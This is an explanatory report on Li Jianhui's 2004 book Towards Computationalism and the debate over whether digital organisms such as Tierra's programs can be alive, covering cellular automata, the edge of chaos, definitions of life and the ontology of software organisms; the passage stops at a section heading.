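# Li Jianhui's Towards Computationalism: the philosophy of digitally created life

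## What is the book, and what research does it rest on?

*Towards Computationalism* (走向计算主义) is a Chinese book on the philosophy of artificial life. Artificial life is the study of life through man-made software, robots or chemical systems that behave like living things. The author, Li Jianhui, is a philosopher of science at Beijing Normal University. China Book Press published the 238-page book in January 2004. Li argues that life is a kind of computation and that software organisms can therefore be literally alive, a position known as strong artificial life. He ends with the broadest form of computationalism, the view that the universe is in some sense a computing system.

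This report bases its account of the book's contents first on Li's (2006) chapter-by-chapter summary in English, in *Philosophy of Artificial Life*, and then on the journal papers he wrote on the same themes from 2001 to 2004. The papers are far more detailed, but they are separate works, and their arguments may not appear in the book in the same form.

Li, born in 1964, studied philosophy at Jilin University and at Beijing Normal University, where he has taught since 1992. His university staff page, *LI Jianhui*, also lists a year at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, six months at Harvard and a doctorate from Peking University in 2002. China's Ministry of Education funded his project "Life, Intelligence and Computation" from January 2002 to December 2004, and he must have finished the book during that period. Li (2003) also acknowledges ministry funding in *人工生命对哲学的挑战* ("Artificial life's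 challenge to philosophy").

The book has seven chapters, and most have a counterpart among the papers. Chapter one, like the paper just named, lays out the questions that artificial life raises for philosophy. Chapter two covers the "logic of life" and the theory behind the field, from John von Neumann to Christopher Langton. Chapter three is about method. Chapters four and five describe artificial life in software and in hardware. Chapter six discusses what life is and whether digital organisms have it, as do two papers from 2002 and 2003, "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life" and "What Is Life?". Chapter seven discusses the ontological status of digital organisms, as did an article in *Philosophy Research* in December 2002. The computationalist conclusion has the same title as a 2003 paper.

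In the summary, Li calls this the first book to explore the philosophy of artificial life systematically. He had written in the 2003 paper that the existing work consisted of papers on single problems and that no systematic book had yet appeared. Yet that paper's reference list includes Claus Emmeche's *The Garden in the Machine* (1994) and Margaret Boden's *The Philosophy of Artificial Life* (1996). Boden's book is an anthology, so Li could fairly say that it is not a systematic treatment by one author. Emmeche's is harder to exclude because it is a single-author book on the whole field. Li also said in *人工生命* ("Artificial life", 2001) that his list of the field's leading ideas combined Langton's thinking with Emmeche's. His claim to be first holds only if a general book like Emmeche's does not count as "systematic philosophy", and he does not explain why it should not.

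### Langton's programme

Langton, an American computer scientist then at Los Alamos, organized the first international workshop on artificial life in September 1987. More than 160 people attended. Li treats Langton's 47-page introduction to the proceedings as the field's manifesto and bases most of his account of the field on it.

Biologists know one example of life, the carbon-based kind on Earth, and they study it by taking organisms apart. Langton wanted to build lifelike systems instead, and so widen biology from "life as we know it" to "life as it could be". He argued that what makes a thing alive is the organisation of its processes, whatever it is made of. One can therefore abstract that organisation, the "logic" of life, from organisms, and whoever reproduces it in another material has made another form of life. The argument depends on its first claim, a philosophical premise that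 no simulation could establish, however lifelike. Langton added that the word "artificial" applies only to the components. People design the chips and the rules, but the resulting behaviour is the system's own and, in his view, as real as the natural process it resembles.

Li distinguishes three ways of building such systems: software, hardware and "wetware", which means assembling biological molecules in a test tube. He says wetware researchers mostly modify existing life, so he gives their work little space and concentrates on software and hardware.

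### From von Neumann to Wolfram

The theoretical half of this research begins in the 1940s with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each time step, every cell updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Von Neumann used a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell to show that a machine can reproduce itself. His design contains a description of the machine and uses it twice. A constructor follows the description as instructions to build the offspring, and a copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so that the offspring has a description too. The proof is about patterns and involves no chemistry, and Li concludes from it that the logic of self-reproduction can be separated from living matter.

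In 1970 the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised a much simpler automaton, the Game of Life. Its cells are either on or off. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell comes on if exactly three are. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and others blink in place. Langton (1990) explains in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* that the proof that the game can compute anything uses gliders as signals and blinkers as storage elements.

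Li writes that Conway proved "the cellular automaton" equivalent to a Turing machine, the idealised computer with an unlimited tape that can carry out any computation. This summary is loose, because the proof covers only the Game of Life, one rule among an immense number. Many other rules empty the grid within a few ticks and can compute nothing of interest. The Game of Life also wasn't the first automaton with this power, since von Neumann's 29-state machine already contained a universal computer. The slip matters a little for the book's argument because it suggests that every cellular automaton can compute anything, when that power depends on the rule. The next two people in Li's story set out to learn which rules have it.

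Stephen Wolfram surveyed one-dimensional automata in the early 1980s and sorted their behaviour into four classes:

- Class 1: almost every starting pattern settles into the same uniform state.
- Class 2: it settles into fixed or repeating patterns.
- Class 3: it turns chaotic, meaning unpredictable to the eye.
- Class 4: it produces complex local structures, some of them long-lived.

Wolfram wrote in 1984 that class 4 is "probably capable of universal computation". *Computation and Universality* (2013) quotes this remark and describes the classification as much disputed since. One problem is that class 4 was never sharply defined. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) pointed out that without a sharp definition, the guess that every class 4 rule is universal can't be checked.

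### The edge of chaos

Langton wanted a dial that would run through Wolfram's classes in order. He chose one state as the resting or "quiescent" state and defined a number, lambda, as the share of entries in the rule table that do not lead to it. With K states per cell and N cells in the neighbourhood (the cell itself included), the table has K^N entries, and if n of them lead to the resting state, then

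λ = (K^N − n) / K^N.

At λ = 0 every cell goes quiet at once. As λ rises, the states in the table become more evenly mixed until all are equally common.

Langton then generated random rules for each value of lambda (λ). In one series he used four states, five-cell neighbourhoods and a ring of 128 cells, and measured how long the automata took to settle down from a random start. They took about 60 steps at λ = 0.40, almost 1,000 at 0.45 and some 12,000 at 0.50. Beyond that they settled into disorder instead of repeating patterns, and did so sooner as λ rose, taking about ten steps at 0.65 and two at 0.70. Langton compared this to the change between a solid and a fluid. A computer has to store information, move it and let stored and moving information interact. Because frozen automata move no information and disordered ones store none, he placed computation, and Wolfram's class 4, in the narrow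 band between them, called the edge of chaos. He also suggested that life itself may have begun near such a transition. In Li's summary, the whole field grows from the idea that life might arise in a medium if the conditions of the edge of chaos are created there.

A small example shows how much lambda leaves out. In the simplest automata, each cell has two states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two immediate neighbours, so the rule table has eight entries. Each rule is named after the binary number formed by its eight outputs.

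| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 122 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 0 as the resting state, rules 110 and 122 each have five entries that lead to 1, so lambda is 5/8 for both. Yet the tables in *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) put rule 110 in class 4 and rule 122 in class 3. The two rules differ in only two entries, and lambda doesn't depend on which entries lead to 1.

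Langton warned that lambda works poorly for such small rule tables, and for that reason he used at least four states and five neighbours. But lambda also has problems with larger tables. In *Structure of Rule Table and Phase Diagram of One Dimensional Cellular Automata*, Sakai and Kanno report periodic, chaotic and complex patterns at the same lambda, and they had to add a second parameter to tell them apart.

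Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield raised a more direct challenge. Norman Packard had used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to evolve automata that could decide whether more than half the cells in the starting pattern were 1s. His evolved rules clustered near lambda values of about 0.23 and 0.83, where he placed the transition to chaos, and he took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos. Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules per generation for 100 generations. Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none fell in the two regions where Packard's had clustered.

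They also gave a reason to expect good rules for the task to have lambda close to one half. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a rule whose table contains far more of one than the other will push some starting patterns the wrong way. The best rule they knew of, designed by hand by other researchers, has a lambda of exactly one half. They claimed only that their result removes the published experimental support for the link between the edge of chaos and computing ability in cellular automata, and they left open whether some better-defined version of the link is true.

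Li's summary, posted thirteen years later, includes none of this and presents the edge of chaos as something Langton "realized". The damage to the book's main thesis is limited, because the case for digital life rests on the premise that form matters and material does not, and the Game of Life is a universal computer even if the claims about lambda are wrong. But if nobody can reliably say where the edge is, or show that evolution moves toward it, the recipe "create the edge of chaos in some medium" gives a builder of artificial life little guidance.

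### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a rainforest biologist at the University of Delaware, started from evolution rather than the edge of chaos. In Tierra, which he wrote in 1990, the organisms are short machine-code programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray (1991) wrote in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that he meant to synthesise life, not simulate it, and that he would count a system as living if it replicates itself and can evolve without a fixed limit.

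A run starts with a single hand-written program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and sits in a memory of 60,000 instructions that Ray called the soup. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself into it instruction by instruction, and divides. The copy gets its own virtual processor and does the same. Ray designed the system to make errors. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flips other bits at random throughout memory at a lower rate, and occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly.

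After some 400,000 executed instructions, the soup is 80 per cent full, with about 375 copies, and the "reaper" starts deleting programs. New programs enter a queue at the bottom, and the reaper removes the one at the top. A program moves up the queue when it makes errors and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions. Programs therefore tend to be deleted as they age, and faulty ones sooner.

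Parasites then evolve. Ray traced one mutation that changes a single bit in the marker of the ancestor's copying routine, so that it looks like the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, without the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, not against reading or execution, so they can live as parasites by running a neighbour's copying routine. Because they are shorter, they are copied faster and spread until hosts become scarce, then decline. The two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

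Ray found programs of length 79 that resist these parasites. When the 45-instruction parasite was placed between two of them, it soon died out. Later a parasite of length 51 got past the resistance. Another type of program, the hyperparasite, exploits parasites. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite keeps control of the parasite's processor and loads it with the hyperparasite's address and length, so the processor makes hyperparasites from then on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. "Social" programs then appeared, which can replicate only next to others of their kind, and finally cheaters that get in between them.

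A parasite evolved in Tierra without anyone writing one, which impressed Li and many others. But Ray had made parasitism possible by letting programs execute each other's code. He also designed the instruction set so that programs could survive mutation, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it.

Li's account of all this is accurate in outline, but one number is wrong. In both the 2001 paper and another in *人工生命* (Li 2003), Li writes that 366 sizes of organism had appeared after 5.26 million instructions, and 1,180 after 2.56 billion. The second figure agrees with Ray's, but for the first Ray gives 526 million instructions. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (万), so Li's "526万" has the same digits as Ray's figure but is a hundred times too small. Li also writes that the burst of new forms took a few hours, which is more consistent with Ray's figure. The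 larger machines Ray used ran about a million instructions a minute, so 526 million would take almost nine hours and 5.26 million about five minutes.

Li and Ray differ more in how they interpret the numbers. Li calls the outcome an explosion of life like the Cambrian, the period when most animal body plans appeared, and says that Tierra showed almost all the features of natural evolution. Ray wrote that his system fell "far short of the Cambrian explosion". Only 93 of the 366 sizes, and 367 of the 1,180, ever reached five or more individuals.

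Ray made open-ended evolution part of his test for life, so it matters whether Tierra keeps producing novelty. In his long runs, programs with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Within another one or two million, communities of programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them, and Ray never saw those give way to anything much larger or smaller. Two communities died out after their genomes had grown too long for the mutation rate. New sizes kept appearing, but more slowly, at about 0.7 per million instructions in the shorter of the two runs that Li cites and under 0.5 in the longer. A new length is also a much smaller novelty than a new way of living, and Ray had studied the ecology in detail only in communities where selection favoured small programs. Tierra surprised Ray repeatedly, but his data do not establish that it would have continued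 to do so. Li also saw a limit and attributed it to the memory and processor of a single computer; he mentions Ray's plan to spread Tierra over the internet.

### Bottom-up method and robots

For Li, Tierra and the Game of Life share a method: the researcher writes rules for small units and lets the behaviour of the whole emerge. Li (2004), in *現代科學中的非中心化思維* ("Decentralised thinking in modern science"), uses the example of Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, which flock and flow around obstacles without a leader. Each bird only keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' speed and steers towards their centre. Simulated termites pile up their dead by following two rules: a termite picks up a corpse when it meets one, and puts it down when it meets another. Such models show that a leader is unnecessary, but showing that real birds and termites do without one also takes observation.

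Li regards work of this kind as a new sort of experiment. His best example, from *計算機仿真實驗* ("Computer simulation experiments", Li 2001), is a virtual cell with 127 genes that Masaru Tomita's group built in Japan. When the group cut off the cell's sugar supply, its store of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, rose briefly before it fell. Tomita had not expected this, and suggested that the early steps of ATP production use up ATP and stop first. The simulation did not have to be alive to give biologists an idea to test in real cells.

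A group of robot builders followed the same method. In *人工智能的新範式* ("A new paradigm for artificial intelligence"), Li (2003) describes Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT, which have no central model of the world and react to their sensors through layers of simple behaviours. Genghis, a six-legged, cockroach-like robot, controls each leg separately and can still climb over a telephone directory. Li also reports the objection that insect-like reflexes are easy and that we can learn nothing about human intelligence from them, and Brooks's reply that only further results could settle this.

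In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used evolution to design robots. As Li describes it, their computer started from immobile models made of rods, joints, actuators and circuits, varied them at random and kept those that moved best. After hundreds of generations, automatic machinery built the best designs out of plastic. The robots were about 20 centimetres long and could only crawl or hop. Li calls them evolvable artificial life, but all the selection happened inside the computer. The finished robots could not copy themselves, which even Tierra's ancestor could do.

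## Can a digital organism be alive?

Weak artificial life is the claim that programs like those in Tierra only simulate living things, much as a weather model simulates a storm. Strong artificial life is the claim that some man-made systems are literally alive, or will be one day. Most researchers can do their work assuming only the weak claim, but the argument of Li's book depends on the strong one.

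Langton held the strong view, which rests on his premise that organisation makes a thing alive, whatever its material. Ray made the same claim about his own programs. Hayles, a literary scholar, highlights Ray's remark that the aim is to "introduce the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium", in which he describes the computer as artificial but the life as natural.

Writers define "strong" artificial life differently. Anderson and Copeland (2002), in *Artificial Life and the Chinese Room Argument*, define it as the thesis that a sufficiently sophisticated computer simulation of a life form is itself a life form. Li's 2018 paper "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life" widens the thesis to cover entities in "a physical or a virtual environment". A living robot would make the wider thesis true even if nothing in Tierra was ever alive. The book's most distinctive claim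 is about software, so Li has to defend the narrower thesis.

### Li's argument

Li's case for digital life has three steps:

1. What makes a thing alive is its organisation and the way it handles information, whatever its material.
2. A computer program can have that organisation.
3. So a digital organism can be alive.

In his English summary of the book, Li concludes that digital organisms can be alive if we accept the information definition of life. The conclusion follows from his premises, so an opponent has to reject either the definition or the claim about programs.

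Li has long defended strong artificial life, including in a chapter of his 2006 textbook, *Philosophy of Life Science*, which is listed on PhilPeople. In the 2018 paper he tries to decide between its supporters and two groups of opponents. One group says that the products of artificial life are not real life, and the other says that they are only simulations of it. These objections differ, because a walking robot really walks and so is not a simulation, but it may still not be alive. The philosopher Margaret Boden argues that digital organisms are not alive because they have no metabolism, while the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that they are only simulations.

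About ten years after his manifesto, Langton admitted in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that a machine could show all the "manifest functions" of life, such as growth and reproduction, without being alive. He thought that living things also direct these functions towards a purpose of their own. Li's definition would remove this further requirement, because it makes having the right organisation enough for being alive, but the definition itself then needs to be defended.

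People assemble a machine from separate parts and give it their own purposes, whereas organisms come from other organisms of the same kind. Langton argued that a machine able to reproduce and evolve could acquire purposes of its own, and that its descendants would be a new form of "natural" life even though people had built the original machine.

This is hard to reconcile with his older view that organisation is enough for life. Suppose someone types out a program that evolved in Tierra. The typed version has the same instructions and behaves the same way, but it has no ancestors. If it is not alive because it did not evolve, organisation is not enough. Li's definition suggests that it is alive, in which case evolution was only one way of producing it.

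### The information definition

Li thought philosophers had neglected the question of what life is. In a May 2003 paper, he complained that since the rise of molecular biology, biologists had found the question too philosophical and philosophers had found it too scientific. He repeated the complaint about philosophers in 2019, when it was much harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life*, few topics in biology have been discussed more, and there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions.

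"What Is Life?", which Li published in April 2003, divides these definitions into substance definitions, which identify living things by what they consist of, and functional definitions, which identify them by what they do. Li favors the functional kind. Duan Yong (2006), another Chinese philosopher of biology, makes nearly the same distinction but favors a substance definition, on which life arises if and only if there is a fairly stable large molecule that can copy itself under natural conditions. This definition rules out Tierra, because no program is a molecule.

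Substance definitions have the same problem Langton saw in biology as a whole, which is that there is only one kind of life to generalise from. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the habit of building our own biochemistry into the definition "Earth chauvinism". Some biochemists reply that life anywhere would need much the same chemistry. They may be right, but a limit on which materials can support life would not make those materials part of what we mean by "alive".

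Li himself proposes an information definition, in which a thing is alive because of how it is organised and handles information. He argued for it in the April 2003 paper, and Li (2019), *On the Definition of Life*, again ended by proposing "a new information definition of life". One reason he gives for taking up the subject, in "Artificial life's challenge to philosophy", is that each age has answered the question of life differently, and it is worth setting out how people understand it in an information age. This explains why the definition appeals to people now, as comparing animals to complicated clocks appealed to Descartes, but it is no evidence that the definition is true.

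The definition is also too broad, because thermostats and spreadsheets handle information. The obvious fix is to require that a living thing use stored, heritable information to build, run or copy itself. Some difficult cases test how well this requirement works.

A mule cannot breed, but its cells constantly use the information in their genes, so it counts as alive if using that information is enough. NASA's working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", has more trouble with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it may exclude mules and include viruses.

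Almost nothing is happening in a dormant seed, so it counts as alive only if being able to use its information is enough, whether or not it is doing so. But then a Tierra program saved on a disk is alive too, or at least dormant, because it would start copying itself again if someone loaded it. Li could accept this, though it would surprise most people.

Viruses carry genes but need a cell's machinery to copy them. Some biologists count a virus as alive, some do not, and some count it as alive only inside an infected cell. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite similarly has to run a neighbour's copying routine, so whatever a biologist decides about viruses should probably apply to it too.

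Computer viruses are a harder case for Li. An ordinary virus stores and follows instructions for copying itself, which is all that Tierra's ancestor does. So if the ancestor is alive, the virus seems to be alive too. One could exclude the virus by requiring evolution, since most computer viruses change only when people rewrite them, while Tierra's programs mutate and undergo selection. But evolution happens to populations, and a condition that requires each individual to take part in it excludes the mule again.

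Mark Bedau, an American philosopher, avoids that last problem by starting from the population. On his view, life belongs primarily to a system that keeps producing new adaptive responses to unpredictable changes, which he calls "supple adaptation". A single organism counts as alive because of its place in such a system, so a mule qualifies through its parents' lineages. Li's paper of May 2003 criticizes this theory.

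The theory oddly implies that a population would stop being alive if it became perfectly adapted to an unchanging environment, even if its members ate and bred as before. It also fits badly with Li's conclusion about individual digital organisms, because in Tierra the primary living thing would be the whole soup, and only while it kept adapting. New forms appeared more slowly in Ray's long runs, so the soup might eventually die while the programs in it kept copying themselves.

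The repaired information definition handles the natural cases about as well as its rivals do. That gives it some support, but mules, seeds and viruses all have the same sort of chemistry, so these cases don't test whether material matters. When the biologist Radu Popa sorted definitions of life in 2004, he put those abstract enough to include computer-based artificial life in a separate "cybernetic" class, where Li's belongs. Such a definition admits digital organisms because of its wording, just as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would exclude them. Li needs a further reason for leaving material out of the definition.

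### Functions that need matter

The usual reason for thinking that a digital organism can be alive comes from functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain role between a creature's inputs, its other states and its behaviour, so a creature with no neurons could be in pain if something in it played that role. Li defines life in a similar way.

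In *Learning from functionalism*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (1991) asks how far this lesson carries over from minds to life. He starts with an undisputed use of computers, as aids to calculation like a pencil or a slide rule. Population geneticists have used them this way since the 1960s. An engineer can also use a computer to work out what happens to a bridge under stress, but that doesn't make the computer a bridge.

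A defender of digital life will answer that simulating some processes amounts to carrying them out. A program that simulates addition really adds, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. But digestion requires breaking down food, so even an accurate simulation of it digests nothing. Functionalism about life therefore supports less than Li needs. It gives a reason to think that a creature made of some other material could be alive if it did what organisms do. Whether software does those things depends on which of them are like addition. Heredity may be, but feeding and keeping warm are not.

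In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), Boden argues that life requires metabolism, and she separates three senses of the word. In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist and act. Digital organisms meet this condition because the computer runs on electricity. In a stronger sense, the thing must have its own store of energy and budget it among its activities. A robot with a battery might do so, but a program does not. In the strongest sense, the thing must use its energy budget to build and maintain its own body through a complex set of chemical exchanges, which excludes both digital organisms and ordinary robots. Boden thinks life requires metabolism in this strongest sense, so she rejects strong artificial life.

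A defender of Li's view can reply that metabolism is a function too, and that processor time plays the role of energy in Tierra. But the electricity goes to the chip whichever program is running, and no program stores any. Even considered as information, Tierra's programs also lack self-maintenance, since the ancestor has no routine for repairing random errors in its code and does nothing else to keep itself in order.

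Tierra's organisms don't repair themselves, but someone could write a program that did, so the lack of self-repair counts against Tierra and not against every possible digital organism. Boden's objection applies to all of them, but it makes the definition of life quite narrow. Someone who would call a self-repairing alien robot alive has to reject her strongest sense of metabolism, though not necessarily the one about energy budgets.

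### Harnad's virtual furnace

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, attacks the other premise, that a program can have the organisation of a living thing. He distinguishes synthetic life from virtual life. He accepts that a synthetic system could differ radically from natural organisms, including in its materials, and still be alive if it stood in the right causal relations to the real world. A virtual system, he argues, consists only of symbols that people can interpret as if they were alive, so it is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. Biologists can use it only as an "oracle" to predict how real organisms behave.

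A year later, Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, added that even the closest model matches its subject "only formally", because someone has to interpret it. He was less sure how closely a synthetic organism must resemble a natural one. He thought it was probably enough for the two to be indistinguishable to natural selection, but left open whether that would require an exact match down to the molecules.

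The furnace comparison fits Tomita's virtual cell, which represents a real cell and makes no real ATP. It is less clear that it fits Tierra, because Ray's programs do not represent particular organisms. When one of them copies itself, a second copy actually exists in the computer's memory and takes up space that other programs could have used. (Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, discusses what such an organism would consist of.) Bedau, in his survey *Artificial Life*, makes a similar point about the Game of Life, whose patterns are a new case of self-organisation rather than a representation of self-organisation in chemistry.

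Bedau also answers the charge that people supply all the meaning. In many artificial life models, an agent's actions have consequences for the agent itself, so he argues that its output means something whether or not anyone interprets it. In Tierra, for example, a misplaced marker leads to short offspring even if nobody is watching. The point about consequences seems right, but Bedau describes them as good or bad for the agent's "well being", and whether a program has any well-being is part of what Harnad disputes. The reply does establish that copying, mutation and selection in Tierra are real events. It doesn't show that the programs have a real metabolism, so it doesn't answer Boden's objection.

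Some people have tried to support Harnad's conclusion with the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about artificial intelligence. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. From outside, he seems to understand the language. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Anderson and Copeland, who count Harnad among those who have used the argument this way, did their best to apply it to artificial life and concluded that it proves nothing there.

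The Chinese room argument fails when it is transferred to artificial life. The man in the original story can tell us that he understands no Chinese, but if he carries out Tierra's instructions with pencil and paper, he can tell us only that he hasn't noticed any new organism. That doesn't show there is none, since people don't notice the bacteria in their gut either. Anderson and Copeland add that there may be other powerful objections to strong artificial life, so their paper removes one argument against it but leaves the question open.

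Searle also argued that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". On this view a chip contains only voltages, and it runs a program only because people treat the voltages as symbols. Evan Thompson, a philosopher of mind, discusses this argument in a paper that connects how symbols relate to matter in living things with how a computer's symbols could mean anything. If Searle is right, a digital organism has its organisation only because its users interpret the voltages that way. The natural reply is that Tierra's programs would go on displacing one another in memory even if all the users left, though Searle could still say that what remained counts as a program only because we describe it as one.

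Li has since taken up the problem behind Harnad's objection, which Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. It asks how the symbols in a machine can have meaning for the machine itself. Harnad proposed tying basic symbols to sensory input. The machine picks out features that many images share and names each category, and it can then build "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes". Li and Mao (2022), in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It*, find inconsistencies in this and every other solution they review. They also reject splitting off a "hard" part of the problem that depends on consciousness, because anything still unexplained could go into it and nobody would ever solve it. They treat the whole problem as one about intentionality, the capacity of a state to be about something. They deny that intentionality is ever intrinsic and look to evolutionary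 robotics for a way forward.

This helps the case for digital organisms somewhat. Li and Mao cite Ruth Millikan, who explains what a state is about by what its ancestors did to be selected. On her account, Tierra's markers could have meaning, since programs that used them properly left more copies. But the experiment they cite, by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, evolved a homing ability in a real mobile robot, and Harnad never denied that a robot could ground its symbols. If Li now thinks that grounding requires a physical body, he has moved towards Harnad and away from his confidence, in the book, in organisms that live only in software.

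### Is there a definition to find?

Both sides have been arguing as if life had a correct definition. According to *The dialectic of life* (Shields, 2012), one side in such debates usually offers a list of criteria, and the other replies that some are not necessary or that all of them together are not sufficient. Popa and another biologist, Edward Trifonov, each sorted dozens of experts' definitions into groups, and Malaterre and Chartier text-mined 30,000 scientific articles for the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the three results, finds only rough overlap, and predicts no consensus. *What Lives?* (Bender et al., 2025) also reports that no definition is universally accepted.

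Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, thinks it is too early to define life. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water" and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid "royal water", and counted both as kinds of water. They could not have corrected this mistake with a better definition, because they lacked a theory of molecules. Biologists do not yet have a comparable theory of life. Until they do, Cleland would use tentative criteria, since a definition could lead people to overlook a new kind of life. If she is right, Li's first premise might still be true, but nobody can know that yet, and Boden has no better grounds for insisting that life requires metabolism.

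One can also doubt that biology needs the concept of life. Biologists can find out whether a system reproduces, evolves or has a metabolism, and it is not obvious what they learn by adding that it is alive. In *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*, Marc Lange (1996) responds to Sober by asking whether "life" adds anything beyond the "signs of life". For those who think it doesn't, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests replacing the word with "metabolic life" and "evolutionary life". In these terms, a mule has metabolic life, Tierra's programs have evolutionary life at least while they are evolving, and there is no further fact about which of them is really alive.

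## What kind of thing is a digital organism, and do we owe it anything?

Even if we ask only whether Tierra's programs reproduce, and not whether they are alive, we still have to say what reproduces. The philosopher Eric Olson thinks that people who claim to have made living things in computers have mostly skipped this step. Being alive is a property, so there has to be a thing that has it. Olson therefore asks what a digital organism is made of, where it is, and what stops it from biting him. The answers are obvious for an elephant, but when a programmer points at a pulsating image on a monitor and calls it alive, it is unclear even what he is pointing at.

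In Tierra, a copy of Ray's 80-instruction ancestor might occupy addresses 1,000 to 1,079 in the soup, with a few hundred other copies elsewhere.

### Olson's four candidates

Olson has most often heard that a digital organism is a pattern of pure information. A program in this sense is what a company copyrights, rather than the copies on particular disks, and it has no location. Olson objects that such a pattern cannot change, whereas living things grow, reproduce and die. If a mutation flips a bit at address 1,040, one copy no longer matches the ancestor's sequence of instructions, but the sequence itself stays the same. It doesn't die when the reaper deletes that copy either. Olson compares calling the pattern alive to calling the species *Elephas maximus*, rather than its individual elephants, a living thing.

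This does not refute Li's information definition of life. Olson agrees that living matter differs from nonliving matter in how its parts interact, whatever they are made of. But an elephant that is alive because of its organisation is still a five-ton animal, and its organisation is not a second animal. Li can say that information makes a thing alive, provided he can identify the thing that is alive.

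Olson thinks the most defensible candidate for a digital organism is a piece of hardware, a spidery object of metal and silicon whose size and mass we could work out. It could move only by taking in new bits of the computer and giving up old ones, and it would die when the program stopped, leaving "a wiry corpse". Olson calls the hypothesis bold but "not obviously absurd". A bacterium also consists of lifeless atoms, which its metabolism unites into one living thing, and an electronic circuit of similar complexity might do the same for metal and silicon. Harnad's comparison with a virtual furnace would not apply to such an organism, because a piece of hardware is physical whether or not anyone interprets it.

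The Tierra program is a poor example of such a circuit, though. The memory cells at addresses 1,000 to 1,079 are no more closely tied to one another than to the cell at 1,080, which may belong to a neighbour, and the same physical processor runs every program in the soup. If an operator copies the 80 instructions to address 5,000, erases the originals, and adjusts the program's virtual processor so that it carries on where it left off, the program behaves just as before. But on the hardware view, one organism has apparently died and another has come to life, because the silicon has not moved with the program.

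A digital organism might instead be a process in the hardware. Nobody doubts that a programmer can start such a process. But Olson argues that if a complex electronic process can be an organism, so can an elephant's metabolism. The metabolism doesn't weigh five tons or have floppy ears, so it isn't the elephant, and there would be two living things where we thought there was one. He adds that there is no such metabolism without an elephant. A living process in a computer should therefore come with living hardware, so the process view has no advantage over the hardware view.

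The objection about two elephants is weaker than it looks, because one could reply that an elephant is itself a long, slow process that atoms pass through, as water passes through a whirlpool. Then there is only one elephant. Steinhart's *The Existence of Software* gives a similar example from the Game of Life. A glider travels across the grid while the cells stay put, so it can't be identical to any set of cells. Yet it has a location at every moment, and it can destroy a blinker by running into it. Steinhart concludes that gliders, like all software, are physical things, namely patterns of electrical charge on silicon.

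He also gives an exact test of when a glider seen now is the one seen earlier. The later pattern B is the same glider as the earlier pattern A if and only if, for some number of steps n,

B = Glider(x, y, s, n).

Here x and y are A's position, s is A's shape (one of the glider's four), and Glider is a short program that draws a glider's successive shapes and positions without using the game's rule.

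By a similar test, the Tierra program does not survive its move to address 5,000, because nothing in its own instructions takes it there. When it does copy itself to a new address, the result is its offspring. A looser test would require only that the later pattern continue the earlier one's computation. But when the ancestor copies itself and the reaper then deletes the original, people describe that as a parent dying and leaving a child. The operator has done almost the same thing, except that the operator also carried over a half-finished computation. It is hard to say whether that is enough to make the copy the same organism, and the question may have no definite answer.

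The last possibility Olson considers is that the organisms inhabit a separate world with its own materials and laws of nature, and the monitor shows pictures of it. If so, moving the program around in our world would make no difference to them. Telepolis' *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* describes someone interrupting a simulation and continuing it on a completely different computer, while its inhabitants carry on as before. The essay compares this to the way a description of a place can exist in several languages and printings.

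Olson also thinks that comparing simulations to literature refutes the idea of a separate world. If programmers create a world by describing it, then Tolkien created a planet with goblins on it by writing *The Hobbit*. Simulations are admittedly more detailed. A program ideally gives a definite result for any starting conditions, whereas some 1,200 pages about Sherlock Holmes give us no way to find out what he would have done in a case outside the stories. But adding detail to a description makes it, if anything, less likely to be true of something. Anyone who accepts the separate world must therefore either find some other difference between simulations and stories or accept the goblins too, and admit that creating life is nothing special because any storyteller can do it.

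### Li's two claims about reality

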